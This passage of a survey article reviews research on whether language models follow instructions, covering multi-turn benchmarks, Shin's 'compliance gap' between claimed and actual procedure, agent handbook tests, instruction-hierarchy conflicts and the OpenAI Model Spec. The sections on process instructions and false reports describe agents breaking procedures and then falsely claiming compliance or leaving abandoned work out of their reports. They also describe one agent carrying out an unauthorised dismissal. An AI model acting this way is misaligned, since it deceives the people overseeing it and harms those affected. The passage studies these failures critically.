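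Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and none was among the strongest available in May 2026. Some may also have lost the first message, because the researchers cut the oldest text when a conversation grew too long for the context window. These cuts can't explain the decline with random changes, because every active constraint there was at most 15 turns old.

### A simulated user who loses patience

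SEQUOR's conversations always run for 50 turns, however badly the model does, but real people give up. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this in *One Battle After Another*. Their benchmark, EvolIF, continues each conversation until the simulated user loses patience.

EvolIF first generates a script for a simulated user. At each turn, the user may stay on the topic, start a new one or return to an old one, and may add, change or drop constraints. The constraints belong to 12 groups, such as length, format and emotional tone. The script never uses two from the same group at once, so the user can't ask for both all capitals and all lowercase. A language model turns the script into messages in the style of one of 500 personas. Programs check nine of the groups, and GPT-4.1 judges the other three.

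Patience starts at 3. If the reply at turn t meets every constraint, patience Pₜ goes back to 3, and otherwise it falls by one:

Pₜ = 3 after a success, or Pₜ₋₁ − 1 after a failure

The conversation ends when patience reaches 0, which takes three failures in a row. For example:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
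| Patience | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the seven turns in this conversation succeeded, so its "robustness", the share of successful turns, is 29%. Its "recovery" rate is 25%, because only one of the four turns that follow a failure succeeded.

Jia and colleagues ran 150 such conversations with each of ten models in late 2025. These are the averages for four of them:

| Model | Turns before the end | Successful turns | Robustness | Recovery |
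|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 66.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 60.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 54.5% | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 39.4% | 19.1% |

The stopping rule lowers the last two measures. A conversation stopped by this rule always ends with three failures, so its last two turns always count as failed recoveries. If it lasted ten turns, its robustness cannot be above 70%.

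Even so, failures clearly come in runs. GPT-5 succeeded on 73% of its turns. If each turn had been independent, three failures in a row would have been rare, and its conversations would have lasted about 68 turns on average instead of 19.

Forgetting is only one possible reason for this. Constraints stay in force from turn to turn, so a model that cannot meet one will keep failing until the user changes the subject or drops the requirement. The hardest group of constraints requires certain keywords to appear an exact number of times. GPT-5 managed this 91% of the time, compared with 9% for Grok 4 Fast and 10% for Llama 4 Maverick. Some of Grok's and Llama's conversations probably ended because the models could not count words, a problem they would have had in the first message too.

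Nobody has shown that the patience score matches the behaviour of real users. Jia and colleagues base it on flow theory, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's account of absorption in an activity. They infer from it that users stay immersed through small disruptions but lose that immersion when failures continue. They also cite research on user frustration with dialogue systems, which makes it plausible that repeated failures drive users away. But they did not derive the number three from data on when people leave, and they report no comparison with real conversations.

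With a patience of 1, a conversation ends at the first failure, and all the models' conversations were much shorter. Changing the patience value barely affected the models' ranking, but it did change the gaps between them. GPT-5's lead over Llama 4 Maverick, measured in constraint satisfaction added up over the conversation, grew from 5.0 to 11.9 as patience rose from 1 to 3.

Other features of the simulated user also seem unrealistic. One good reply fully restores its patience, and a missing comma reduces that patience as much as a reply in the wrong format. The simulated user never complains, because its script does not depend on what the model writes. A real copywriter would probably point out the fourth sentence, which might help the model recover, or might leave after a single mistake if the catalogue was due at noon. GPT-5's 19 turns are a reasonable basis for comparing it with other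 models, but they don't predict how long people will put up with it.

### Why another test found no effect of length

Xu, Chen and colleagues found contrary evidence with ComplexIF, the 2026 benchmark of conversations with one to three constraints. The share of individual constraints that models met showed no trend across conversations of four to ten user messages. Models met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in meeting several constraints at once rather than in remembering them.

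They suggest that much longer conversations may behave differently. Length is surely part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because accuracy in SEQUOR declined noticeably within the five or ten turns between replacements.

The tests also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In SEQUOR and EvolIF, a model continues from its own replies, including any mistakes. After it writes one four-sentence summary, which is the wrong length, it may copy that length in its next reply. In ComplexIF, the tested model writes only the last reply. A strong model wrote all the earlier ones and probably followed most of the instructions, so the tested model has few bad examples to copy.

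ComplexIF's solvability filter may also matter, since the strong model may have failed some of the removed tasks because the conversation was long. The researchers then balanced the remaining tasks so that each length was about equally common, which would hide any tendency of the filter to remove more long conversations.

The constraints also differ in difficulty. ComplexIF's program-checked constraints are so exacting that models met only 37.5% of them on average. A model that can't put a keyword at an exact position will fail whether the user asked for it one message ago or nine, so forgetting can't lower its score as much. SEQUOR's constraints are mostly easier, so models start with high scores that can fall further. SEQUOR's questions also follow a person through a whole day, while each ComplexIF conversation develops a single task, which may keep ComplexIF's original request more relevant.

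Neither team varied these features one at a time. A useful experiment would run SEQUOR's conversations with earlier replies that all obey the instructions. If the decline disappeared, the cause would be the models' own mistakes rather than the length of the conversation.

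## Instructions about how the work is done

The constraints discussed so far describe the result, such as a summary of three sentences. A process instruction describes how to do the task. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that can open files and run programs through software tools, to write the lamp summary and adds, "Read the whole data sheet first." An agent that reads only the first page might still produce three formal, accurate sentences. A verifier or judge that sees only the summary could not tell that the agent broke the instruction.

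Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gives an example where the procedure matters more. An auditor tells an assistant to open each of fifty files individually, without using scripts or other agents. The assistant agrees, then processes all fifty with a single batch call. Its report may still be correct, and the violation appears only in the tool log, where the surrounding software records every call the model makes to a tool.

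A model can get the answer right while breaking the required procedure, or follow the procedure and get the answer wrong. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, wrote procedural rules in a formal logic so that a program could check them against a tool log. A rule might require a citation after every search, for example. They gave seven models arithmetic tasks with fixed procedures. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B passed 68.6% of those checks but gave the right answer only 43.3% of the time. Some of DeepSeek's violations may have been harmless, because making several calls at once instead of one after another could also break the rules.

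### The Compliance Gap study

Shin measures the difference between what a model claims and what it does:

compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the model's text includes a claim to follow the process instruction, and the actual rate is the share in which the tool log shows that it did. The gap is the difference between the two, so a model that agrees in all ten sessions but complies in three has a gap of 70 percentage points. A model that openly declines and uses the batch tool has no gap, even though it hasn't followed the instruction.

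The paper, from May 2026, covers 2,031 sessions, most of them with six models from 2024 and 2025. In the main experiment, each model had fifty files to check and received the request in four framings, with ten sessions for each. The table shows the average share of files that each model opened individually:

| Model | Default | Explicit ban on batch reading | Urgency | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
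| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% | 62% |

Shin emphasises the results for the default wording, where the models followed the procedure in none of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it. However, Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", which on its own does not specify a method. The models' agreement suggests that a fuller instruction appeared elsewhere in the prompt, but the paper is unclear on this. If there was no such instruction, a batch call would not be a prompt contradiction.

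The explicit-ban column is better evidence about prompt contradiction because its instruction is unmistakable. Four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually, and the average across all six was 66%. In another experiment, a single mid-session correction restored compliance in all 30 default sessions. Batch reading therefore seems to be a default behavior that a clear instruction usually overrides, except in GPT-4o and Llama.

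Compliance also depended heavily on the task:

| Process instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision (an audit trail) | 97% |

Shin's explanation is that people who rate responses during training reward detailed reasons but not the order of the steps, because they can see only the reasons. This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary how the models were trained. An audit trail is also closer than the other four tasks to an ordinary constraint on the result, because a recorded reason is part of the output.

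Models fail to follow these instructions partly because a shortcut is available. When Shin removed the batch tool from the file-reading task, average compliance across three models rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini reached 100%, but Llama reached only 24%. The first two were evidently able to open the files one by one, but the result is little evidence of whether they would choose to, since they no longer had a faster option. The masking task never had a batch tool, and models still didn't follow the required order in 96% of sessions.

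All of this work is by a single author, and its five types of task cannot represent process instructions in general. The paper's two theorems are meant to make the conclusions more general.

### Whether the gap is inevitable

Developers often train models on human preferences. People compare responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Shin's first theorem concludes that a compliance gap is "structurally inevitable" when this training rewards text without observing actions. It has three premises:

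1. What the user gets out of the work depends on the model's actions.
2. The reward depends only on the model's text.
3. The same text can accompany different actions.

Suppose two versions of a model both write "I will read each file individually" and produce identical reports. Version A opens fifty files one at a time, while version B makes one batch call. Both receive the same reward, so training does not favor A's behavior, even though it serves the auditor better.

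The training gives the model no reason to become B either. To get a positive gap, the last step of Shin's proof also assumes that rewards favour promises to follow a procedure and that the model's actions favour shortcuts. Both may often be true, but neither follows from the three premises. The formal version of the third premise is also stronger than the version above, because it requires a model's actions to vary even when it earns the highest possible reward. This excludes the consistently obedient version A by assumption. The variation could also be harmless, such as a change in the order in which the model opens the files.

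The premises therefore show that text-only rewards allow a gap, not that they always produce one. Shin's own results fit this weaker conclusion, since Claude Sonnet 4 complied fully when the prompt banned batch reading.

Developers can also change the second premise. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a reward that depended mostly on its tool calls. Half of the reward came from the weighted share of procedural rules that the calls satisfied, and the rest came from the final answer and the similarity of the calls to a correct sequence. On the full benchmark, the rule score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and the share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The experiment does not show whether the method works on large models with real tools, but it does show that a reward can take the procedure into account. Shin accepts that the theorem does not apply to such rewards.

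### Whether text can reveal the gap

Shin's second theorem concludes that no person or model can detect the gap from text alone. It starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let B be the model's behaviour, Y its text, and f(Y) any judgement that a reader makes from the text. Then:

I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that no reader can learn more about the model's actions than the text contains, but it does not determine how much the text contains.

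To get from "no more than the text contains" to "nothing", Shin separates out the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict:

D = B − E[B | Y]

E[B | Y] is the best prediction of the behaviour B (here, whether the assistant opened the files) from the text Y, and D is the difference between B and that prediction. Shin defines the compliance gap in terms of D and assumes that D is independent of Y, so the text carries no information about D. But the auditor wants to know B, and the text may still predict B well.

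For example, suppose half of all sessions comply, and a detail from deep inside a file appears in 90% of reports from compliant sessions and 20% of the others. An auditor who judges compliance by whether that detail appears will be right 85% of the time, which is consistent with the inequality.

This example violates Shin's assumption of independence. A report with the detail has an 82% chance of being compliant, so D is either 0.18 or −0.82. Without the detail the chance is 11%, so D is either 0.89 or −0.11. The possible values of D therefore depend on the text. When compliance is yes or no, D can be independent of the text only if the text determines compliance completely or gives no information about it. The theorem therefore comes close to assuming its own conclusion.

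Shin also tested whether people could tell genuine, false and partial compliance apart. Ten volunteers without special expertise read the text of 29 sessions and sorted them into these three categories. Shin excluded one rater who had information about the tool calls. The other nine barely agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.13), and their majority verdict identified none of the 15 compliant sessions.

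The raters did not recognise any of the 15 honest sessions as honest. Random verdicts would have been right about five times, so a score of zero suggests that the raters leaned towards suspicion. It doesn't show that they missed false claims, because someone who called every session false would also score zero on these 15 but would catch every false session.

Six language models judged the same texts. They were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and 60% at best. These scores are only weak evidence that the text helps, because 15 of the 29 sessions were compliant and always answering "genuine" would score 52%. Shin compares the scores with 33% for random guessing, which would make the text look more informative. The flaw in the proof is a better objection to "undetectable". Shin's advice to check the log is sensible, because programs that read the tool logs told compliant from non-compliant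 sessions with at least 95% accuracy.

### Long instructions for agents

Shin reviewed about 75 benchmarks and concluded that none had measured whether a model followed the user's procedure. At least one, *SOPBench* (2025, first released as AgentOrca), came close. It tested whether agents followed operating rules and routines on 663 tasks in five domains, but these were standing rules rather than a user's own request.

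*AGENTIF*, a 2025 benchmark of 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, mixes requirements on the result with requirements on the use of tools. o1-mini met the largest share of individual constraints, 59.8%, while QwQ-32B had the highest rate of meeting every constraint in an instruction, 27.2%. o1-mini met 66.1% of formatting constraints, but only 43.2% of tool constraints, such as a ban on internet access, and 37.5% of constraints that apply only under some condition. More than 30% of the failures on conditional constraints came from misjudging whether the condition applied. On instructions longer than 6,000 words, the leading models almost never met every constraint.

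AGENTIF grades only a model's final response, so it can catch a call to a forbidden tool there but not a step that the agent skipped earlier. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole sequence of tool calls. Its software turns written manuals into rules that the log of calls must follow. One such rule is that an agent must check the stock before assigning a warehouse worker to collect an item. The researchers tested six models on 285 tasks in six domains, and none reached very high compliance. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a required call that the agent never made or made with the wrong details, and a skipped step is hard to notice in the finished work.

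The newest models also struggle with long procedures. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) tests agents on 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The prompts are short, such as a request to handle the day's emails according to the handbook. Programs check whether the agent produced what the handbook requires and avoided what it forbids. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met every criterion in 36.2% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 23.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10.0%. Many failures were narrow, and allowing one failed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's June pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%, although the missed criterion was often an approval or a required stop.

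In one task, the handbook allowed a dismissal only with written authorisation from either of two named people. A vice president who was not one of them sent an email ordering an employee's immediate dismissal. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial, it searched for the authorisation, found none, and went ahead anyway.

In another task, an agent had to confirm that a patient's laboratory test was no more than six months old before sending a request to an insurer. The test was one day too old, but Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the test file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. HANDBOOK.md detected the failure because its programs inspect the final state of the files and messages, which should not have included the request. If the test had been a few days newer, the agent could have skipped the same check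 and passed.

### False reports and integrity

According to Panavas and colleagues, in nearly every failed run the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated. They read the failures closely but give no exact count.

In a report like Gemini's, the model breaks an instruction by skipping the check, then wrongly reports that it followed the procedure. The second failure bears on integrity, which Mayer and colleagues judge partly by whether actions match words. If an assistant admits that it used a batch call because fifty separate calls would take too long, the auditor may doubt its ability but knows which files to recheck. If it instead claims to have opened every file, the auditor doesn't know that anything needs rechecking. Once the auditor discovers the claim was false, the assistant's other reports become doubtful too,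 including the accurate ones.

Shin argues that the compliance gap is a failure of integrity rather than ability because models comply when they have to. This argument fits Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, which opened every file once the batch tool was gone. It fits Llama less well, since Llama's compliance reached only 24%.

The timing of the claim also matters. "I will read each file" is a prediction, and the model may turn out to be unable to carry it out. When the model writes "I have read each file", its context normally includes the record of its calls, so it has the information it needs to report correctly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) checks agents' claims against these records without pressuring or instructing the agents to lie. Shin's verbal compliance rate, as defined, could count both kinds of statement, so a large gap may consist of broken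 promises, false reports or both.

*AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, describes clear cases of false reporting. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance while cleaning up a Gmail account and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In a Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested items but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions. A user could check each listed addition and find nothing wrong, because the report left out the abandoned removals.

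An auditor can check whether a model did what it said it did without deciding whether it intends to deceive. But these studies compare reports with records and do not measure users' trust. It is reasonable to infer from Mayer and colleagues' account of integrity that a false report damages trust more than an admitted shortcut, but these experiments did not test that.

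## Why models fail to follow instructions

A tool log can show that a model broke an instruction, but not why. Researchers have proposed several causes. The evidence is stronger for conflicting instructions and training rewards, because researchers have changed these and measured the effect. The evidence for trained habits and the difficulty of tracking a constraint through a long text is weaker, because researchers mostly infer these causes from patterns in test scores.

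### Habits that override the request

Developers train models on example answers that follow conventions, such as correct spelling, comments in code and advice in lists. When a user asks for something else, the model may produce the usual form anyway. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, call this "cognitive inertia". They listed conventions of training data, reversed them, and wrote 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. LLM judges graded the answers, and their verdicts matched those of human experts 98% of the time in a check. These are the English scores, out of 100, of three models from 2025:

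| Type of request | o3 (high) | Claude 4 Opus, reasoning on | Qwen3 235B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code without comments | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Include a set number of typos | 88 | 84 | 36 |
| Avoid the usual format, such as lists | 68 | 47 | 22 |
| Answer some easy questions wrongly on purpose | 79 | 90 | 22 |
| Answer only from a text that contains a falsehood | 82 | 85 | 52 |
| Follow an instruction that changes partway through the prompt | 85 | 61 | 59 |
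| Answer a simple question that resembles a classic puzzle | 71 | 62 | 47 |
| Notice that every option offered is wrong | 57 | 30 | 35 |
| Overall | 76 | 67 | 40 |

Formatting habits seem especially strong. When a prompt asked Claude 4 Opus to describe planning a week's trip without a list or separate segments, it still wrote ordinary paragraphs. Omitting comments from code was much easier, even for Qwen, so models can drop some habits on request.

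The last two types in the table are poor evidence of whether models follow instructions. One question, about how many televisions a factory makes in 20 days, has four answer choices, all of them wrong. A model that picks the nearest one has made a mistake, but nobody told it to reject the options. The overall score therefore mixes failures to follow instructions with reasoning errors.

The researchers also sampled 32 answers per question and kept the best. Four of the five models they tested this way scored around 90 or higher, which they take as a sign that the models can do the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 independent attempts.

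This study did not test whether changing a model's training would remove the habit. The experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues comes closer to showing that training examples affect how well models follow instructions, because a model did worse on sentence limits outside the range it had trained on.

Habit does not explain every failure on the benchmark. One prompt asked for three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively. Claude 4 Opus overcame the habit of correct spelling but got the counts wrong, putting no typos in the second sentence and four in the third.

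### One decision or many

A model can follow an instruction to include the word "solar" by using it once, but it must get every word right to follow an instruction to keep all words to eight letters or fewer. If it gets each word right 99% of the time, it will write a flawless 50-word text about 61% of the time and a flawless 200-word text about 13% of the time.

Vasileva, whose benchmark combines up to twelve constraints, gives outputs partial credit as well as a pass or fail. Suppose the lamp summary must have exactly 50 words and the model writes 48. The partial score is 0.96, but the output fails. If a model writes ten such summaries, four with 50 words and six with 48, its average partial score is 98% and its pass rate is 40%. Vasileva calls the difference, here 58 percentage points, the comprehension-maintenance gap:

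gap = average partial score − pass rate

A large gap suggests that a model understood the constraint but did not keep to it throughout. In her August 2026 results, the gap was 50 points for limits on word length and 2 points for required words. Across the 36 constraint types, pass rates also tended to fall more steeply as she added constraints when the gap was larger (a correlation of −0.58 between the gap and the slope of the decline).

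She concludes that added constraints use up a limited resource that tracking also needs. But the size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. A check that nearly always gives 1 or 0, such as whether a data structure is valid, leaves almost no room for a gap. Letter bans also fit the theory badly. They had a gap of 49 points, yet in prompts with eight or more constraints they kept 95% of their single-constraint pass rate. Most violations came in the first fifth of the response, which doesn't look like fading attention. A more direct test would keep the constraint the same and vary only the text length.

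### What training rewards

A model can do the user's task well and still break an instruction about it. If training rewards the finished task or the reader's overall impression, it may do little to teach the model to follow such instructions, as Shin argued about process instructions.

*MultiVerse* (November 2026), a benchmark for agents, takes tasks that a reference model could solve and adds instructions about how the agent should behave. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent passed every check on the task and on its final response but violated one of the added instructions. Violations were most common for instructions about the content and format of replies, when to ask for clarification, and procedure. The result is consistent with training that favours task success, but it doesn't establish the cause, because the designers added the instructions to make solvable tasks harder.

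The training experiments with verifiers are better evidence. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that lost most of its IFBench gain once its reward also depended on predicted human preference, while the general quality of its answers recovered. There can therefore be a trade-off between following instructions and general answer quality, at least in a model of this size. The same trade-off may explain failures in the largest commercial models, but that is an inference.

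### When instructions conflict

A model sometimes receives conflicting instructions and cannot follow them all. For example, a shop's system prompt may require at least ten sentences when a customer wants fewer than five. The usual rule is to prioritize the system prompt, then the user's message, then the earlier conversation, then text returned by tools. This order lets a developer set rules that users, or a web page that an agent reads, cannot cancel.

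Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the first part of this rule on six models from 2024. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as English or French and capitals or lowercase. Each constraint had a turn in the system prompt while its rival was in the user's message. Programs then checked whether the reply met the system prompt's constraint, the user's, or neither. The first column below gives the pass rate for one constraint without a rival, and the others give the share of replies that met the higher-priority constraint:

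| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with "You must always follow this constraint" | Conflict, with both constraints labelled and ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |

Labelling worked best, but it is rarely practical because a developer doesn't know in advance what users will ask for. The models seldom mentioned the conflict. Qwen did so 0.1% of the time, the lowest rate, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 20.3% of the time, the highest. Habits also affected which constraint the models followed. When both constraints were in the user's message and had equal priority, every model tended to choose lowercase text and the higher sentence count. Geng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on some kinds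 of conflict and tested it on others, but the improvement was inconsistent.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered more of the hierarchy, with 3,538 examples across nine tasks. It compared each model's score when all the instructions agreed with its score when a lower-priority instruction conflicted with a higher-priority one. GPT-4o fell from 91.0% to 70.0%, Claude 3 Sonnet from 85.1% to 30.7%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 78.8% to 14.0%. OpenAI had trained its models to follow the hierarchy, which may explain GPT-4o's lead, although the models differ in many other ways.

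Models also followed the higher-priority instruction more often when it was worded more strictly than the conflicting one, and less often when the conflicting one was stricter. Adding a general statement of the priority order to the system prompt brought no noticeable improvement. This is consistent with the success of labelling, because Geng's labels identified which of two particular constraints should take priority, while the general statement left the model to infer it.

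The tests of long conversations leave open whether models copy their own mistakes, a question that one IHEval experiment helps answer. The system prompt set a format, and the researchers varied the earlier turn. The average score across six models was 79.6% when everything in that turn respected the format and 68.9% when the earlier reply broke it. It fell to 59.5% when the earlier user message also conflicted with the format, and to 17.7% when the current message did. A bad example in the conversation therefore makes models less likely to follow the format, but a new conflicting instruction has a much larger effect.

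Both studies varied the conflict while keeping the tasks the same, so they show that conflict causes models to disregard priority. But users would not see many of these errors as failures. In 87% of the errors on IHEval's formatting tasks, the model followed only the lower-priority instruction, so the customer who wanted fewer than five sentences would usually have got them, against the shop's instructions. The scores are for models from 2024 and earlier, and current models may respect the hierarchy more often.

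### When the request is ambiguous

A vague request leaves the model to guess what the user wants, and a wrong guess disappoints the user. *DevIntent* (2026) measured this with 49 programming tasks. Each prompt stated one requirement and left out others that the developer wanted. In August 2026, code from Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the stated requirement 5.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1's code failed it 7.3% of the time. Among the solutions that met the stated requirement, 42.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's failed the first unstated one.

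The stated and unstated requirements were different, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. The outcome also depended on whether the model's default suited the developer. In two tasks, the developer wanted results in ascending order but the prompt didn't say so. In one, every otherwise correct solution got the order wrong. The other asked for a number's prime factors, which the usual method finds in ascending order anyway, and every solution got the order right.

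Ambiguity causes a prompt contradiction only when the model misreads a constraint stated in the prompt, because an output cannot contradict an unstated wish. For example, the model may interpret "formal" less strictly than a copywriter intended. DevIntent's low failure rates for stated requirements suggest that many complaints about code not following instructions may be about requirements that users left out of their prompts.

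### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes lists of numbers called activations. If the activations were reliably different when the model was about to break an instruction, software could warn the user or correct the model in time.

Some of the evidence shows only a correlation between a model's activations and whether it follows instructions. *Representations in Motion* (2026) tracked how the direction of a model's activations changes from layer to layer when the model is given an instruction, such as to lie. This pattern of change was weaker in models that did not reliably follow the instruction. The study compared models, so it doesn't predict which replies will fail.

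In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. They found that models gave less attention to the constraints in the prompt while writing their answers if they had first reasoned step by step. They suggest that this partly explains why the models followed instructions less well after reasoning. However, attention weights add up to one across all the preceding text, so a long stretch of reasoning would draw some attention away from the prompt simply by adding more text.

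Changing the activations is a stronger test. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from a successful run into a failed one and check whether the output recovers. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* applied this to four Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts where the model followed the instructions either with reasoning on or with it off, but not both. Patching the stage at which the model processes the prompt fixed 32% to 58% of failures on constraints of exact local form, such as "no commas", but only 14% to 40% on constraints that require planning across the whole answer. Some failures therefore depend on the model's state before it generates any output. The method needs a successful run to copy from, so it helps to locate the cause of a failure but is not a practical fix.

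Activation steering avoids that problem by pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) applied it to instructions in general. *SAIF* (2025) finds what to steer using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features. It describes earlier steering methods as too coarse to explain something as complex as an instruction. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) applies steering to conflicts between the system prompt and the user's request, on the view that a model can internally give the request too much weight.

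### Whether reasoning helps

Li and colleagues' main result was that models followed instructions less well when asked to reason step by step before answering. Of 14 models, 13 did worse on IFEval and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench, which has 1,150 more complicated instructions. Later results are mixed, and ComplexIF, described in an earlier section, found large gains. Each row below compares scores on the same measure, but the measures differ between rows.

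| Model | Kind of reasoning | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | prompted | IFEval | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | built-in | IFEval | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | built-in | IFEval | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Hunyuan-4B | built-in | IFEval | 61.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | built-in | Inverse IFEval (English) | 40.3% | 54.2% |

The large losses came mainly from prompting models to reason when they had no special training in it. Models with built-in reasoning showed small changes on IFEval. The two Qwen3 235B models in the last row are separate versions, so other training differences may explain some of that gain.

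The kind of constraint matters at least as much. Li and colleagues read the answers and found that reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with odd requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. Reasoning hurt when a model focused on content and broke a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that the prompt had ruled out.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* found a similar division in June 2026. With reasoning on, overall scores for the five Qwen3 models fell by at most 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on planning constraints and lowered it by 8.5 points on constraints of exact local form. The researcher defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same division then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Longer answers explain much of the loss, since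 they offer more chances for an error such as a stray comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points.

This helps to reconcile the studies. IFEval contains many simple constraints that a model can already meet without reasoning, and a longer answer can only make it more likely to break them. A model has more to gain from drafting and checking when it faces Inverse IFEval's unusual requests or ComplexIF's harder constraints. Even on Inverse IFEval, though, reasoning did not always help. On questions where every option was wrong, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 5.9%, while the version without reasoning scored 34.8%.

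What a model writes while reasoning can also affect how well it follows instructions. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) inserted guidance at the start of four models' reasoning, and their IFEval accuracy rose by about 3% to 7%. *StateWise* (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B list the constraints currently in force before each reply in a conversation, and its success rate fell by 19 points. Only 0.3% of the model's lists were correct. They left out some rules and invented others, and these errors probably carried over into the replies. The guidance in the first study may have helped because it came from the researchers.

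A model that mentions a constraint in its reasoning may still violate it. In the Qwen3 models, how closely the reasoning dealt with a planning constraint had almost no correlation with whether the answer met it (about 0.02). Users should therefore still count the sentences in an answer even if the model's reasoning includes "I must write exactly three sentences".

### When the model is meant to disobey

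Developers intend some departures from a request. OpenAI's Model Spec is a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants models to understand what people are trying to achieve, beyond their specific instructions, so that models can use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

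Faithfulness to intent has limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new version in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. A chain of command determines which instruction applies when two conflict. If the shop's system prompt requires formal English and a customer asks for slang, a formal reply contradicts the customer's request but is what the Spec calls for. The Spec also calls for the model to refuse requests that would cross a firm safety boundary. But a four-sentence lamp summary is a failure if the user asked for a different length and no one else specified one.

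Other cases are harder to classify because they depend on the user's intent. Suppose the model adds a fourth sentence to warn that the lamp isn't waterproof. It may have judged correctly that the copywriter would want the warning, or it may have overridden a limit that the page layout depends on. We can't tell which from the prompt alone. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

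The Spec is also a statement of aims, so it cannot explain why a particular model did what it did. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Even when the Spec permits a model to depart from an instruction, the model may have done so by mistake.

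## Broken instructions in real use

In ordinary use, unlike in a benchmark, nobody checks every output against constraints chosen in advance, so researchers usually learn of a broken instruction only when a user complains. The best records come from programming, because some developers publish their full conversations with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands.

### Complaints about coding agents

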